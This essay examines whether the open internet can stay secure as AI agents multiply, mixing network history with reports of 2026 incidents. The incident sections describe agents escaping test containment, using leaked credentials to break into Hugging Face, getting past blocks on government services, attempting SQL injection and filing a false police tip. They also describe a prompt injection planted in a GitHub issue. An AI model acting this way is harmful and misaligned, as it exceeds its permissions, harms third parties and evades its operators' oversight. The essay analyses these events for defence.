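# Can the open internet stay secure as autonomous AI agents multiply?

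## What is open about the internet?

The internet is a network of networks. Telephone companies, universities, governments, cloud providers and private firms each run their own equipment, and they can exchange traffic because they all follow the same small set of technical rules, called protocols. No central office approves new members, new services or individual messages. Anyone who can get a connection can contact machines around the world and build new services without asking the operators of the networks in between. The term "open internet" describes the public internet as a network that works this way.

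The internet's shared rules let almost any machine send traffic to any other without first proving who is behind it. That default dates from a time when a limited number of machines were connected. It now also applies to AI agents, which are software driven by an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. Some agents work for attackers, and others do things that the people running them never asked for. Whether the default can stay secure with agents on the network depends first on what it covers, which is less than most descriptions of the internet suggest.

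### One request, step by step

When a laptop at home fetches a page from a web server, a computer that sends out pages on request, it first looks up the server's numeric address from its name. It then sends its data in packets, short blocks that each start with a header. The header holds a destination address and a source address, so that the server can reply. In IPv4, the older of the two versions of the Internet Protocol now in use, an address is a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. Each packet also carries two port numbers, which identify the programs sending and receiving it. A server normally receives encrypted web traffic on port 443, and the laptop picks a temporary port for the reply.

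Routers, the machines that connect networks, read a packet's destination address and pass the packet a step closer to it. They don't need the source address to do this and usually don't check it, so a sender can write a false one.

When the packet arrives, the server is already listening. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the current standard for such connections, defines the listening state as waiting for a request "from any remote TCP peer and port". A three-way handshake follows. The laptop sends a packet with a starting number, say 100. The server answers with its own starting number, say 300, and confirms the laptop's by giving the next number it expects, 101. The laptop confirms the server's number with 301, and the connection is open. The laptop normally waits until then to send its request for the page.

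Those three packets contain no name, password or signature. Their main purpose, according to Eddy, is to stop old duplicate packets from opening connections by mistake. If the calling machine returns 301, it has presumably received 300, so it can probably receive traffic at the address it gave, but the packets don't show who owns the machine or what the owner wants.

Encrypted websites still accept connections from strangers. The server proves that it controls its domain name, which protects visitors from impostors, but visitors usually don't have to prove who they are. Even when a site requires a login, the server accepts a visitor's packets, runs its networking and encryption code on them, and sends back a login page before the visitor enters a password. A stranger can therefore try to exploit any mistake in that code without logging in.

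### Why the network does not check

The classic justification for leaving such checks out of the network is *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984), a paper by three MIT computer scientists. They argued that some functions need the knowledge and help of the applications at the two ends of a connection, so the network cannot provide them completely by itself. A partial version inside the network may still be worth having, but only to improve performance.

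The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a file that has to move undamaged from one computer to another. Even if the network checks every packet, the file can arrive corrupt because a disk misread it, a program copied it wrongly, or a machine crashed halfway. So the transfer program has to compute a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) for the finished copy, compare it with the original's, and try again if the two differ. With that check in place, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries. Programmers at MIT had relied on a network that checked packets on each hop between gateways (now called routers). One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. This damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

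Saltzer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to security. If the network encrypted the data, users would have to trust it with their keys, the data would be exposed between reaching the machine and reaching the application, and the application would still have to check that the message was authentic. This is a good reason for a bank to verify its customers' identities itself rather than leave that to a router.

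The end-to-end argument is weaker when one of the ends can't be trusted. It assumes that whoever runs the application wants the function and will implement it, which an attacker won't. The 1984 paper accepts, in a brief passage, that a network might encrypt all traffic automatically to stop a misbehaving user or program from leaking information, but treats this as a separate requirement. It also calls the end-to-end argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", so citing it as a ban on security inside the network overstates the paper's claim.

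One of the three later described what the internet's designers had been trying to achieve. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, named as the top goal the interconnection of networks that already existed (DARPA is the US defence research agency that paid for the work). Beneath it he put seven more, in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail.
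2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates many kinds of network.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Attaching a machine takes little effort.
7. Someone can account for the resources that people use.

Clark insisted on the order, and wrote that a different one would have produced an entirely different network. The designers expected military use, so survival came first and accounting last; a commercial network would have put them the other way round. (The accountability in the seventh goal is closer to metering than to policing.)

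To meet the first goal, the designers kept the records of each conversation in the machines at the edge of the network. If routers kept these records, the loss of a router could destroy the conversation. At the edge, the records disappear only if the machine that needs them does. Clark called this fate-sharing. It helps the network survive failures, but as a side effect, routers have little basis for judging whether the machines at the edge are behaving properly.

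The list does not include security. When Clark republished the paper with a commentary in 2013, he remarked that it seemed "somewhat odd" that the word had not even come up. Security came first in a list of requirements for a new architecture that he had drawn up around 2008. He also conceded that the original architecture has no approach to machines that misbehave. By his account, the designers had foreseen that problem but had no idea how to think about it.

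### Four kinds of openness

People call the internet open for at least four reasons, and much confusion comes from using arguments for one kind of openness to defend another.

The internet is open in four ways. Anyone can attach a machine or start a service without a licence from the network, which is close to Clark's sixth goal. Any connected machine can by default send traffic to any public address, which is called global reachability. People can make contact anonymously, which here means without proving a legal or lasting identity, though they may still be traceable. Finally, people can publish pages that anyone can read without an account or a fee.

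A service can be open in some ways and closed in others. A bank's web server accepts packets from anywhere but shows an account only to a customer who has logged in. A site for whistleblowers may accept anonymous messages while publishing nothing. A phone on a mobile network is connected to the internet, but strangers usually cannot open a connection to it.

Closing one kind of openness need not close the others, and closing the wrong one may achieve very little. A forum that requires its members to register with a passport ends their anonymity, but a stranger can still attack the server code that runs before the registration page appears. To prevent that, the forum would have to restrict reachability or fix the code.

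### What remains of the default

Today's internet departs from the design described so far, as it already did a quarter of a century ago. In *Internet Transparency*, Carpenter (2000) defined transparency as the original idea of one universal set of addresses, with packets flowing from source to destination essentially unaltered, and concluded that the internet had lost it. Companies had installed firewalls, which intercept all traffic at the network's border and let through only selected kinds. Many organisations had also moved their machines onto private addresses, which work only inside the organisation, and connected them to the outside through a device that translates between private and public addresses.

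Almost every home now has such a translator in its router. When the laptop sends its first packet, the router replaces the private source address with the household's single public one, chooses a source port, and records the pairing in a table. The server replies to that address and port, and the router uses the table to pass the reply on to the laptop. An unsolicited packet matches no entry, so the router has nowhere to deliver it unless someone has set up a standing rule for it.

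Devices began sharing addresses because addresses were scarce. According to APNIC's *IP addresses through 2025* (2026), an annual review from the registry that distributes addresses in Asia and the Pacific, some 30 billion devices share about 3 billion publicly advertised IPv4 addresses. Sharing has divided devices into clients and servers. Clients, such as laptops and phones, can start an exchange with a server but not with one another. Applications that could not work under this limit have dropped out of use.

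Almost any device can still send traffic to any public address, but the public addresses that can receive it now belong mostly to servers, home and office routers, and other devices that people have exposed on purpose or by mistake. Together these are still a very large target. Devices behind a router are also at risk, because they open connections to the internet and process whatever comes back. If an attacker gains control of one device in a house, that device can usually contact the others directly.

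The protection that address sharing gives is also something of an accident. Carpenter warned against treating private addresses as a security feature, because a simple filter can hide a public address just as well. A router protects the household by dropping uninvited packets, which it can do with or without shared addresses. This matters for IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, which has enough 128-bit addresses to give every device a public one. *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (2025), a study of homes that have moved to IPv6, found that millions of home routers do not turn on the firewall that would replace the lost protection. Detection seems to lag as well, since scans that set off alerts over IPv4, some within four minutes, set off none over IPv6. Devices in homes without that firewall are gradually becoming reachable from the internet again, though nobody chose this. APNIC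 sees no common sense of urgency about the move to IPv6, so protected and exposed homes will probably coexist for years.

Anonymity has also declined, partly because many services now require an account and partly because IP addresses can be traced, though how far depends on who is tracing them. A website sees a public address and a port. Registry records show which provider holds the address, and the provider may be able to match it to the subscriber using it at a given time. That subscriber could be a family, a café or a company with a thousand staff. Some people also route their traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), so the website sees the VPN's address instead of theirs.

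Many providers add a second layer of address sharing, known as carrier-grade translation, which puts many households behind one address. *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 analysis by Giotsas and Fayed from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic, reports that hundreds or even thousands of people can share a single address. To find one of them, an investigator generally needs the address, the port, the exact time, and a provider that has kept the translation records. Massive's *What Is CGNAT (Carrier-Grade NAT)?* says that providers can trace any session to an account and that the law requires many of them to keep the records. This is a vendor's glossary, not a legal authority, and retention rules differ between countries, but the technical point is sound. A visitor's provider can therefore often identify the account, even though the website usually can't identify the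 visitor.

Treating an address as one person does measurable harm. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise addresses shared by many people through carrier-grade translation, and compared how websites treated them. On average, 7% of requests from these shared addresses looked automated, against 13.1% for other addresses (the medians were nearly equal, at just under 5%). Yet Cloudflare's customers throttled the shared addresses three times as often, most likely because many people's legitimate requests together look like one very busy visitor. This most affects regions that came late to the internet and received few addresses, including much of Africa.

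### Machines, flaws and agents

A home security camera illustrates the remaining terms. The camera is an endpoint, a machine at the edge of the network like a server or a phone, rather than a router that carries other people's traffic. Suppose the camera's built-in web page mishandles an overlong username in a way that lets the sender take control. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. A working method of using it, such as a script that sends the right username, is an exploit. The manufacturer can fix the flaw with a software change called a patch, but the patch helps only the cameras that someone updates. An attacker who takes over thousands of unpatched cameras and directs them together has a botnet. If the attacker's program also copies itself from camera to camera without human help, it is a worm.

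Attackers did all of this long before AI agents existed. Definitions of an agent vary in breadth. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes anything that can perceive, decide and act autonomously, even physical robots. For network security, the software matters, and so does its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and must answer for it. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) describes an agent as an intermediary with delegated authority and rejects as naive the view that it is just another user. It argues that the people and organisations that set an agent's objectives and grant its permissions remain responsible for both.

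That seems right as a principle, but the network doesn't support it. A packet from an agent has the same header fields as a packet from a person's browser, and none of those fields is for an operator's name. The camera's owner would see only an address, which hundreds of households might share or which might belong to another hijacked camera.

In the camera's case, reachability let the hostile packet in. Anonymity only made the culprit harder to find. The freedom to join let a careless manufacturer put a bad product online, just as it lets everyone else put good ones there, and the freedom to publish played hardly any part. Agents may change how much each kind of openness contributes to the harm, since they can read everything public, contact everything reachable, and do both anonymously. Which of the four kinds of openness create the danger, and which can people keep?

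## What changes when strangers are autonomous agents?

The owner of a badly secured camera can go years without trouble because breaking into it would take more of an attacker's time than it is worth. Much of the internet's security has relied on attacks not being worth the effort. Agents change this because they can cheaply do the part of an attack that used to take a person's time.

### The cost of trying

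An attacker who is out for money will try a target when

*p* × *V* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the attempt succeeds, *V* is the value of success to the attacker, and *C* is the cost of the attempt, including the attacker's time and any risk of punishment.

Suppose a dentist's office runs an old server. An attacker has a 1% chance of getting in and could make $2,000 from the patient records, so an attempt is worth $20 on average. If the attempt takes $200 of skilled labour, it isn't worth making. If an agent can do the same work for $2, the server is just as secure as before, but the attacker now gains $18 on average and has reason to try every other dentist's office in the country.

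| In this illustration | Human labour | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $200 | $2 |
| Average profit per attempt | −$180 | $18 |
| Break-even prize, at a 1% chance | $20,000 | $200 |
| Break-even chance, for a $2,000 prize | 10% | 0.1% |

The break-even prize is *C* divided by *p*, so it falls a hundredfold when the cost does. At this level of weakness, attacking any system worth between $200 and $20,000 to the attacker used to lose money on average and is now profitable. Obscure and low-value systems lose the protection that the high cost of an attempt gave them without their owners knowing it.

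The inequality probably understates the change, because it treats each target separately. A human attacker has limited time and skips many profitable targets in favour of better ones, whereas someone with agents can run as many copies as the computing budget allows. But if thousands of attackers all go after dentists, the price of stolen patient records will drop, and so will the $2,000.

Finding targets had become cheap long before agents. In 2013 Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, published ZMap, a program that could check one port on every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes from a single machine with a fast connection. It sends the first packet of the handshake to each address and notes which ones answer. Since then, no owner has been able to count on going unnoticed among four billion addresses. (IPv6 is another matter. At ZMap's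 speed, about 1.4 million addresses a second, trying every address in one standard home network would take some 400,000 years, so attackers have to learn those addresses in other ways.)

Agents can now do much of the work that follows a scan. The scan itself produces only a list of machines that answered, and a person used to have to work out what each machine was, who owned it, which attacks might work against it, and what to do once inside.

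### Agents in attackers' hands

A campaign in early 2026 closely followed this pattern, although the attacker used AI more as an assistant than as an autonomous agent. Amazon's report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. The attacker scanned for management pages left open to the internet, tried commonly reused passwords, and got in where the owner required only a password. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

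The firewalls contained more passwords and maps of the networks behind them. The attacker used these to copy the complete login databases of several organisations and to probe their backup servers, which is often a step towards ransomware. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to generate the plans and write the tools. Amazon could reconstruct all this because the attacker had left the plans, the code and the victims' data unprotected on a public server.

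AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium, and the AI only partly made up for it. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against patched software and closed ports. When a network was well defended, the attacker moved on to an easier one. In the inequality, AI had greatly reduced *C* but barely changed *p*. A second login factor, or a management page hidden from strangers, would have stopped most of this.

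The second case involved real agents and a more capable attacker. On 21 October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed a series of intrusions to Storm-0940, its name for a group that it links to the Chinese state. The ARTEX program coordinates a team of agents, using whatever AI model the user chooses, and can carry out an intrusion with little human help, from first surveying the target to stealing data. ARTEX's developer had published it earlier in the year as a free tool for authorised testing, as Greig reported in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026). He withdrew it in October, after attackers had used it against banks in South Korea. The Chinese Foreign Ministry denied any knowledge of the attacks on the banks.

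News reports have tended to conflate two campaigns with very different results. *A password spray hit 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants* (Rojas, 2026) does this in its headline, though the article itself distinguishes them. In one campaign, from 10 to 14 October, the agents tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. They made more than 151,000 attempts, over 111,000 of them in a single day, and Microsoft saw none succeed. Nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, meaning the service had stopped accepting guesses for the account. Even attempts that take little effort are of little use to an attacker once a lockout has pushed the chance of success close to zero.

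In the other campaign, the agents used credentials that Storm-0940 had stolen, instead of guessing. These belonged to ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that backs up organisations' Microsoft and Google data and therefore already had permission to enter their accounts. The agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations, making up to 2,900 attempts a minute. Most attempts failed, but according to Greig, Microsoft found that the group had gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations", in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them. At that speed, an intrusion could begin and succeed overnight, before an organisation's security staff returned to work.

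Refusing strangers would not have helped much in the ConnectWise case, since the agents used the credentials of a service that the victims had already given access. The agents added speed. A stolen credential works only until its owner notices the theft and cancels it, and the agents could try thousands of systems before that happened.

Attackers can also use agents to search what other people publish. Early in November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for the secret keys that applications use to log in. Programmers have always left such keys in public code by mistake, and many of these mistakes did no harm because nobody happened to look. An agent can search everything public for a key and try it at once, so the freedom to publish plays a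 larger part here than in the example of the hijacked camera, where it hardly mattered.

Later that month, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the tool, including Salt Typhoon, which is known for breaking into American telephone companies. According to Microsoft, they used it to speed up work they were already doing, such as surveying networks, attacking logins and exploiting web applications. So at least six capable groups had used this free program within a year of its release. Its author has decided to stop publishing it, but that doesn't remove the copies people already have.

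### Agents that strayed

In a second group of incidents, nobody set out to attack the victim. The most serious began at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that make its public models refuse this work. According to an account OpenAI later published, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then looked for material that would help them with the test and inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have it.

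On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a dataset that anyone could download, and shared them with other agents. Over the next three days the agents combined such credentials with flaws they found in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their code on 41 of the company's production servers, took full control of at least one, reached some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* adds that the agents took about 17,600 actions during the intrusion, and that they also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

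When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could not say whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on 19 July, and connected it to the intrusion the next day. An ordinary victim has a poor chance of tracing an agent to its operator if even a company with OpenAI's resources realised only a week after the intrusion ended that its own agents were behind it.

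Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. All four occurred in security tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe. That is mildly reassuring, though in most of those transcripts the model probably had no way to reach an outsider's system.

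The UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed a different kind of accident in its *Incident Report*. It had deliberately given agents access to the open internet for a test, and some of them attacked real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 instances across 122 attempts at two of its challenges in late July, according to the technical paper, which Willison quoted in *Incident Report* (2026). None of the attacks succeeded.

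All of these were security tests, in which someone had asked a model to hack something. The agents that had been given mundane tasks are more surprising. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, and Corridor, a security company, found traces of them in public records of web requests. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that on 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site that publishes statistics on schools. The requests match a question, from a public test of web research, about which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of racial bullying.

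At one point the agents sent the site a series of odd values, apparently to see how it would respond. About 40 seconds later they tried an SQL injection, an old attack in which the sender adds database commands to an ordinary query, hoping the site will run them. The attack failed, and the department said it had seen no effect on its services.

Something similar happened at Library and Archives Canada, whose search page received 899 requests on two days in May and June, all about divorces between 1905 and 1911. Thirteen contained attacks, which apparently also failed. The Canadian government said nothing indicated a compromise, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

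More than 10,000 of the requests to the education site carried a tag beginning with "oai", which points towards OpenAI, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the Canadian requests to the company. In both cases the agents sent their requests through a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on demand. Whatever the agents' reason, the sites would have seen the archive's address instead of the agents'. The researchers found no instance in their data of an agent obtaining anything that wasn't already public.

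According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on an Australian government statistics service in June. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Officials were not aware of it accessing any personal medical information.

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have entered their systems during pre-release testing (Sabin, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, 2026). The notices did not confirm break-ins, and many of the cases involved databases and websites that were already public.

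Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) eight days later. It describes agents that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a token or fee required to access some data, used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government in the United States. The company called the real-world impact minimal and judged these cases much less severe than the four intrusions, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

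*Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that one of the forms was a false tip about an unsolved murder, which a Claude model had sent to the Philadelphia police in July. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". No security measure failed, because a tip line is meant to take messages from anyone, without proof of identity. An agent can mislead the people who run such a service, or waste their time, just by using it.

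The inequality fits these incidents badly because *V* depends on what the target holds for a criminal, but on finishing a task for an agent that has strayed. Owners therefore can't judge the risk from such agents by how valuable their site is to thieves. Few criminals have much use for Edwardian divorce records, for example, but an agent might still go after them if its task required them.

### New danger or old weaknesses?

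People disagree about how much these incidents show has changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, treated them as a warning about the models. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the industry may have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to strengthen its defenses. Altman's company caused the largest incident, so he has some interest in presenting it as evidence of a wider change. But he also paused model training because of it, which is expensive.

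Many security specialists think the attacks exploit old weaknesses. Jack Cable, Corridor's co-founder, who co-wrote the study of government websites, told Sabin that the hacks he had seen were rudimentary and mostly relied on kinds of flaws that defenders have known about for decades and know how to prevent. Michael Morgenstern, a consultant, agreed that none of the attacks were new, but said that one person with AI can now run them at scale. Cable also found it "quite concerning" that agents given mundane tasks were attacking anything at all.

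The record mostly supports this view. Attackers breached FortiGate owners through reused passwords, leaked keys and exposed management pages, and OpenAI's agents began their Hugging Face intrusion with leaked credentials. The view fits the rest of that intrusion less well. The agents then found and used flaws that nobody had told them about, so fixing known problems gives only limited protection against agents like these.

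Konstantinos Komaitis had earlier argued that people remain responsible for the agents they send out. In *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment* (2026), he points out that the internet did not fail in July. Shared protocols, public documentation and open code make it easy for independent systems to work together, and they also let an agent find its way around the internet. He wants ways to establish whether an agent is acting within the authority its operator gave it, rather than a less open network.

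Komaitis is right that the internet worked as designed, but it's less clear that this is a defence of the design. He also writes that today's internet can identify who is connecting. It can when a client has logged in, but it can't identify most strangers. Hugging Face, for example, could not have learned from the network who was connecting.

Most of the evidence for the charge of negligence comes from OpenAI's own report. In late May, its staff noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and made some repairs, then resumed its security tests on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet again. Axios'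 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the company's concession that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, which seems too lenient a description of its conduct.

Negligence explains how the agents got loose, but not why they then attacked strangers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better containment during tests would address only the poor security, but the models' faults can persist in ordinary use. However, released models come with safeguards that were switched off for the security tests, so the rate of bad behaviour in those tests is a poor guide to the rate among the public's agents.

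On balance, old weaknesses are under new pressure. The familiar remedies worked where people had applied them. Lockouts stopped 151,000 guesses, and the FortiGate attacker gave up on patched networks. But a large part of the internet has got by without those remedies because nobody bothered to attack it.

Even a very low rate of straying can matter if there are enough agents. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that agents carry out a billion tasks a day and that one in a million leads an agent to try to break into somebody else's system. That would be a thousand attempts a day with no criminal behind them.

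### Visitors that sites want

Nobody has a reliable count of agents. Imperva, which sells bot protection, estimated in its 2025 *Bad Bot Report* that automated programs made up 51% of web traffic in 2024, and that malicious ones alone made up 37% of traffic. The much lower shares that Giotsas and Fayed found at Cloudflare aren't comparable, because averaging across addresses can give a quiet household as much weight as a busy data centre. Neither set of figures separates AI agents from the search-engine crawlers and simple scripts that have been around for decades, and an agent that uses a normal browser can look just like the person it works for.

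Individual products give some idea of how fast the number of agents can grow. OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on its owner's computer and manages mail, calendars and files, came out in November 2025. A social network for such agents registered more than 1.5 million of them within a week of opening, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Registrations are easy to create, however, so that figure is a poor measure of how many agents were active.

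Many websites want visits from agents, so they have reason not to block them all. Writing for Cloudflare in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni argue that an agent booking a table or looking up a product is acting for a paying person, so a site that blocks it turns away a customer. They also report that well-behaved bots make billions of requests for pages that have not changed since the last visit, which costs site owners money and benefits nobody. Cloudflare has a commercial interest here because it sells tools for admitting, charging and refusing agents, including a way for agents to sign their requests, but the point about customers holds regardless.

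The US education site shows why sorting visitors into good and bad would achieve little. The site publishes statistics for people to look up, and the agents had come to do that, so a check on arrival would have let them in. A limit on volume would have caught the two hundred thousand requests, but not the SQL injection, which was a single request sent in the middle of legitimate research. The same agent may well have been responsible for both the research and the injection.

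A welcome agent can also come under someone else's control. Language models read instructions and information as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide an order in a web page or a message that an agent may then obey. This technique is called prompt injection. Krebs on Security describes how it was used against Cline, an AI coding assistant. Cline's developers used an agent to sort problem reports, which any GitHub user could file. On 28 January 2026, an attacker filed one whose title looked like a complaint about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get the package into an official Cline update. As a result, thousands of computers installed a copy of OpenClaw that their owners hadn't asked for and that had full access to the machine.

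## How was the internet hardened after its worms?

Automated attackers have threatened the open internet before. Between 1988 and 2004, a series of worms spread without human direction, and the largest infected hundreds of thousands of machines. Companies and engineers responded mainly by securing the machines connected to the network, while leaving the network itself open.

### The worm of 1988

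On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first worm to cause widespread trouble. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly at universities and research laboratories.

Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* describes several ways the worm could get into a machine. It could get a mail program to run commands through a testing feature that many administrators had left switched on. It could also send 536 bytes to a program with room for only 512, and the excess overwrote adjacent memory and gave the worm control. Three later worms, Code Red, Slammer and Blaster, also relied on this kind of flaw, called a buffer overflow. The worm also guessed passwords from a list of 432 words, then from the machine's own dictionary. Once inside a machine, it often reached neighbouring ones without a password, because their users had set them to trust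 each other.

The worm did harm by infecting the same machines repeatedly until they had no capacity left for anything else, although it destroyed no files.

Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected. The press reported 6,000. According to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, MIT had estimated that 10% of its machines were infected, and somebody applied that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users at other sites put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) gives at least one computer in 20, or about 3,000. The lower figures seem more credible, since MIT was not a typical site.

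The worm never infected the equipment that carried the traffic. In transit it looked like any other traffic, so people had to fight it on the computers connected to the network. Programmers at Berkeley posted fixes for the main flaws within about a day, but many sites had disconnected themselves to stay safe and so couldn't receive them. A month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not sent their customers a patch.

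DARPA, the agency that had funded the internet's design, responded that same month by founding the Computer Emergency Response Team, now the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. It had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, but no authority over anyone. It gave people a place to report flaws and learn about fixes, but did not change the network or the computers connected to it.

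There is little sign that this reduced attacks. In the weeks after the worm, intruders entered computers at two research institutions through a flaw that Berkeley had patched in October. GAO found that one institution had not yet received the patch from its supplier, and that the other had installed it on many machines but not on the one the intruders found. Incidents reported to the centre rose from six in 1988 to 82,094 in 2002, though much of that rise must reflect the growth of the internet.

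### Faster than people could respond

Three worms between 2001 and 2003 made this a problem for everyone, not just researchers. All three exploited flaws in Microsoft software for which the company had already published patches.

| Worm | Time from patch to worm | Machines infected | Early doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 16 days | 359,000 in under 14 hours | 37 minutes |
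| Slammer, January 2003 | About six months | At least 75,000 | 8.5 seconds |
| Blaster, August 2003 | 26 days | More than 100,000 in a week | About 9 minutes |

Code Red attacked web servers. The first version, on 12 July, spread slowly because every copy worked through the same list of addresses. A version released a week later picked addresses at random and caused the epidemic. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted the infected machines by watching for those that tried to contact addresses where no computer existed.

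The number of infected web servers rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening as people went home. A default setting had exposed many of these machines, which Moore and colleagues suspected were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

The researchers also tested 10,000 of the infected machines each day to see whether their owners had installed the patch. Despite heavy news coverage, patching was slow until the worm began spreading again on 1 August. After that, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%.

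Slammer spread too fast for any of this. Code Red had to complete a handshake with each target before it could send its code, so it spent most of its time waiting for replies. Slammer attacked database software that accepted single packets without a handshake, and the whole worm fitted into one packet of 404 bytes, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, an early report by Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It carried no instructions to do damage, but the flood of copies disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre.

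Within an hour of the outbreak, many sites were blocking the port that Slammer used. In their fuller study, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) concluded that this relieved congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. They also warned that fast worms made less popular software worth attacking. A worm that finds 75,000 vulnerable machines in ten minutes could find 20,000 machines running a less common program in under an hour. Agents now pose a similar problem for the owners of obscure systems, because they make small targets worth attacking.

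The Blaster worm spread through a flaw in a part of Windows that ordinary home computers ran. Microsoft announced the flaw on 16 July 2003 and withheld the technical details. According to Errata Security (2013), a security company's blog, one team of researchers worked them out in an hour and had a working exploit about three hours after that. Someone published an exploit on 26 July, and Blaster's author copied code from it for the worm, which appeared on 11 August.

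Estimates of the worm's reach vary enormously. Researchers watching unused addresses saw at most 106,000 infected machines in a day, whereas Microsoft said its removal tool had helped clean 8 million computers in January 2004. Both figures could be right, because an observer outside a network misses infections that never send traffic past its border.

### Closing the machines

Microsoft had started with its own code. In January 2002, after the Code Red and Nimda worms of 2001, Bill Gates sent the staff a memo that put security ahead of new features. The following month, the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system so that its programmers could take security training and search the existing code for flaws (Directions on Microsoft, 2002). *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes how Microsoft later turned the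 exercise into a standard procedure, which required programmers to consider likely attacks while designing a product, then to scan, review and test the code.

This changed the endpoints only as people replaced their software. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000, which predated the procedure, and 24 for Windows Server 2003. That is encouraging, but bulletins record flaws that Microsoft has fixed and are a poor measure of how many attacks succeeded. The review also missed the flaw that Blaster used, so Windows Server 2003 went on sale with it.

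Turning on the Windows firewall by default probably did more. The firewall had come with Windows XP since 2001 and would have stopped Blaster, but Microsoft had left it switched off. Many users never noticed it. Those who turned it on found that it blocked things they wanted to do, such as sharing a printer, according to eWeek's *Windows XP SP2*. Three days after Blaster appeared, Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003) reported that new copies would ship with the firewall on.

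Existing users got the new default with Service Pack 2, a free update that Microsoft had planned for 2003 and released in August 2004. The improved firewall let a computer open connections and receive replies, but blocked unsolicited incoming connections unless someone had made an exception. Microsoft also rebuilt core parts of Windows to make buffer overflows harder to exploit. It worked with chip makers to add a way to stop processors from running code in memory meant only for data.

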